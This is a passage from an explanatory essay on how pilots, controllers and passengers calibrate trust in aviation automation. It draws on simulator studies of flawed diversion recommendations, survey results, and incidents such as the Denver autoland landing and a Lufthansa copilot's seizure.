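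Blame also affects what the next pilot does. Other pilots criticized some early users of the Cirrus parachute because they thought those users could have landed normally. Cirrus credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since its first real use in 2002. If the FAA punished the Denver crew, a pilot with a failing heart might hesitate to leave autoland running. More crews will soon face the same choice. Regulators approved autoland for its first twin-engine jets in 2026, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, and Garmin expects approval for three Cessna Citation models in 2027.

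### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when how much someone relies on a system matches how reliable it is in the current situation. Over-trust is relying on a system when the alternative would be better, as the Cali crew did when they accepted a new route from their computer without checking where it led. Under-trust is rejecting a system that would do better than the alternative, as the Air France 447 crew did with a correct stall warning. Because calibration depends on the situation, the same pilot can be right to rely on autoland after a stroke and wrong to rely on it on a clear day.

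Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, tried to trace how trust changes during a flight. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted a small two-seat aircraft with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land, and recorded about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed the videos and flight data and rated their trust at each moment from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust the task required, and the pilot took over when the required trust exceeded the actual trust.

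The demand was lowest during taxiing and highest during landing, when the pilot kept a hand near the switch that disengages the software. In cruise, the software always flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot, and trust slowly rose. Some reactions had little to do with safety. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the software was too slow for them, and they distrusted sudden nose drops after takeoff even when these were harmless.

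This evidence is thin because the five participants rated their own past flights from memory and recordings, five of the seven researchers work for Ribbit, and the analysis covers only normal flights. It does suggest a plausible way for trust to become misplaced. Trust may build up during long stretches of cruise and then carry over to landings and emergencies, where the software is much less proven.

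### Following a bad recommendation

A stronger experiment tested what pilots do when software gives them flawed advice. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 airline pilots fly an A320 on a desktop simulator and decide where to divert in three situations. A tablet beside the simulator listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. Each pilot used one of four versions of the tablet display, with eight pilots per version.

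One version only listed the facts. Another ranked the airports and recommended up to three. A third gave hints throughout the flight by marking possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red, but never recommended an airport. The last version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the first situation, an engine failure, the software gave good advice. The researchers put it first so that the pilots would begin to trust the system. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the software recommended nearby Hanover. It did not account for the other flights that would also divert there and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the software ignored anything not shown in the table.

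| Version | Chose Hanover without considering the traffic | Time saved deciding after the engine failure, compared with facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

In the Hamburg case, all five pilots who started from the recommendations missed the traffic problem, while two of the three who began with their own ideas spotted it. Nobody was short of time, so haste does not explain the mistake. The hints also misled some pilots. The display marked slightly wet runways in red, which drew several pilots toward Hanover even though they knew the wetness did not matter.

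Each group had eight pilots, so the estimates are uncertain. Only the difference between recommendations and plain facts was statistically significant, and the true increase in risk could be anywhere from nothing to very large. Hanover was also one of the airline's preferred airports, and a controller would probably have warned a real crew before they got there. The direction of the result is still believable, and the effect would matter more for a glide planner like Atkins's, because a crew without thrust has little time to find a mistake.

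The time savings are a reason not to give up on such tools, since a pilot who decides a minute and a half sooner after an engine failure has more options left. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots given both hints and recommendations decided about 82 seconds faster than those given recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were apparently faster because they had already made a plan and the software confirmed it.

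In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the software took into account, such as whether its flying time included the approach. Far fewer asked how it worked. A short list of what a system leaves out may be more useful for judging how far to trust it than an explanation of its reasoning. Some pilots suggested that the software should show its choice only after they had made their own, as a good captain lets the first officer choose before sharing a view.

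### Controllers judging software

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when experts can see the software's reasons. Air traffic controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon calculates the best combined plan for all the aircraft involved. The screen showed which other aircraft each program was taking into account, and Falcon's also showed its planned routes.

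The display helped the controllers find faults, such as Hawk guarding against one aircraft catching up with another that was only 12 knots slower. They could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have released to its own navigation. Falcon showed more of its plans, but they were harder to follow. Trust fell when a program repeated a mistake. The researchers also found that controllers could understand a program and consider it safe, yet not trust it because it did not work to their professional standards.

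The study is preliminary, does not give the number of controllers and took no measurements, but its main finding fits the Canadian pilots' impatience with slow taxiing. Experts rate software lower when it does a job differently from them, whether the difference is a real fault or only a matter of habit. An on-screen explanation helps them tell which it is, so it can lower trust as well as raise it, and an increase in trust is the wrong measure of how good the explanation is.

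### What passengers say

Passengers cannot inspect the software or watch the instruments, so their trust depends mostly on airlines, regulators and the safety record. Surveys of passengers' willingness to fly without pilots have produced very different results.

| Survey | Who paid for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, 8,000 people | UBS, a bank estimating airlines' savings | 54% unlikely to take a pilotless flight, 17% would |
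| 2019, over 22,000 people in 11 markets | Ansys, an engineering software company | About 70% willing in their lifetime, 58% within ten years |
| Reported in 2024, US adults | Air Line Pilots Association, a union | Nearly 80% would feel less safe on remotely operated aircraft |
| Reported in 2024, international | International Transport Workers' Federation | 76% not comfortable without a pilot on board |

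Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study* reports the first result and adds that half of the respondents would refuse a ticket even if it were cheaper. Creedy's *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (2019) reports the second. The two union figures come from a commentary in Fortune (2024) by the head of the pilots' association.

The survey results match the sponsors' interests, but the questions also differ. A person can be willing to fly without a pilot someday, feel less safe doing it, and refuse to do it this year. None of the surveys shows that opinion has changed over time, because no two asked the same question. They also measure how people feel about an aircraft they have never seen. People in Hefei have already taken thousands of short flights without a pilot, though those who dislike the idea presumably chose not to fly.

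Whether the public's caution is justified depends on the aircraft. No manufacturer has shown that a pilotless airliner would be as safe as one with two pilots, so refusing to board one today is reasonable. But if the pilot of a small aircraft that has autoland becomes unresponsive, pressing the autoland button is by far the best choice for a passenger who cannot fly, and a general dislike of automation would be dangerous.

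### One crash or one rescue

People often decide whether to trust automation based on a single event. Some cite the 737 MAX crashes as proof that software cannot safely have control of an aircraft. Others cite Captain Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson as proof that no machine could replace a pilot. Since December 2025, people have also cited the Denver landing as proof that machines can do the job.

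*The Birds and the Brains* (Pont, 2024) gives a good example to support the argument for pilots. Rudy Pont, an Airbus captain, was accelerating through 100 knots on takeoff when dozens of small birds appeared above the runway. Braking at that speed was risky, and a normal climb would have taken both engines into the flock. Pont lifted off, held the aircraft a few feet above the runway until it had passed beneath the birds, and then climbed away. He doubts that any automated system would have done the same, and he is probably right about the systems now in service.

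He also helped to analyze a survey of European pilots about times when they had to switch off the automation or depart from procedures to stay safe. Of 1,428 replies, 77 percent involved automation behaving inappropriately. The survey asked only about cases in which a pilot had stepped in, so this figure shows what led pilots to intervene but doesn't measure how often automation fails. Asking only about times when automation had caught a pilot's mistake would likewise have made pilots look unreliable.

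Investigators rarely write about the times when automation works, but a Spanish investigation covered one. On February 17, 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 205 people on board left the cockpit over Spain to use the toilet. Thirty-six seconds later, the copilot had a seizure. According to Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, a Czech account of the investigation, the copilot's involuntary movements switched off a flight control computer and pushed a rudder pedal with up to 488 newtons of force, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. The autopilot corrected the resulting bank and kept the aircraft on course. The captain tried the normal door code five times, then used the emergency code, and was back in his seat about ten minutes after the seizure began. The flight diverted safely to Madrid.

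Few people remember that flight, and an ordinary autopilot rather than an advanced emergency system kept it safe. But captains leave a colleague alone partly because the autopilot is flying, so automation also helped create the situation. Human successes are missing from the record too. Pont points out that pilots, controllers and mechanics constantly make small corrections and rarely report them, because they regard them as their job. Accidents prevented by automation and by people both go uncounted, so nobody can tell from memorable cases alone which are more common.

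A single failure can be strong evidence of a narrow problem. A pilot's mistake may be peculiar to that pilot, but a software flaw is present in every aircraft with the same version. Airbus was right to act on thousands of A320s after one pitched down over Florida, without waiting for a second case. The incident was a reason to distrust that version of the program, but it had no bearing on autopilots in general.

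The Denver landing is weak evidence that autoland is reliable, because a system that worked only 5 percent of the time would still have a one-in-20 chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Garmin's extensive flight tests are far better evidence. Joe Casey's rough estimate of 250,000 flight hours in equipped aircraft before Denver adds almost nothing, since autoland was idle for nearly all of them. The Hudson landing is similarly weak evidence about pilots, because the Pinnacle crew in 2004 also lost both engines and died.

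Even a long record of success may not show how a system handles emergencies. Suppose a system completes every ordinary flight safely but crashes in half of all emergencies, and one flight in 10,000 has an emergency. It would complete 99.995 percent of its flights, and its record would look excellent to anyone who did not count emergencies separately. The Lufthansa autopilot was close to a similar limit. In two of three similar cases that the Spanish investigators reviewed, a sick pilot's movements disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft stayed safe because a second pilot was in the cockpit.
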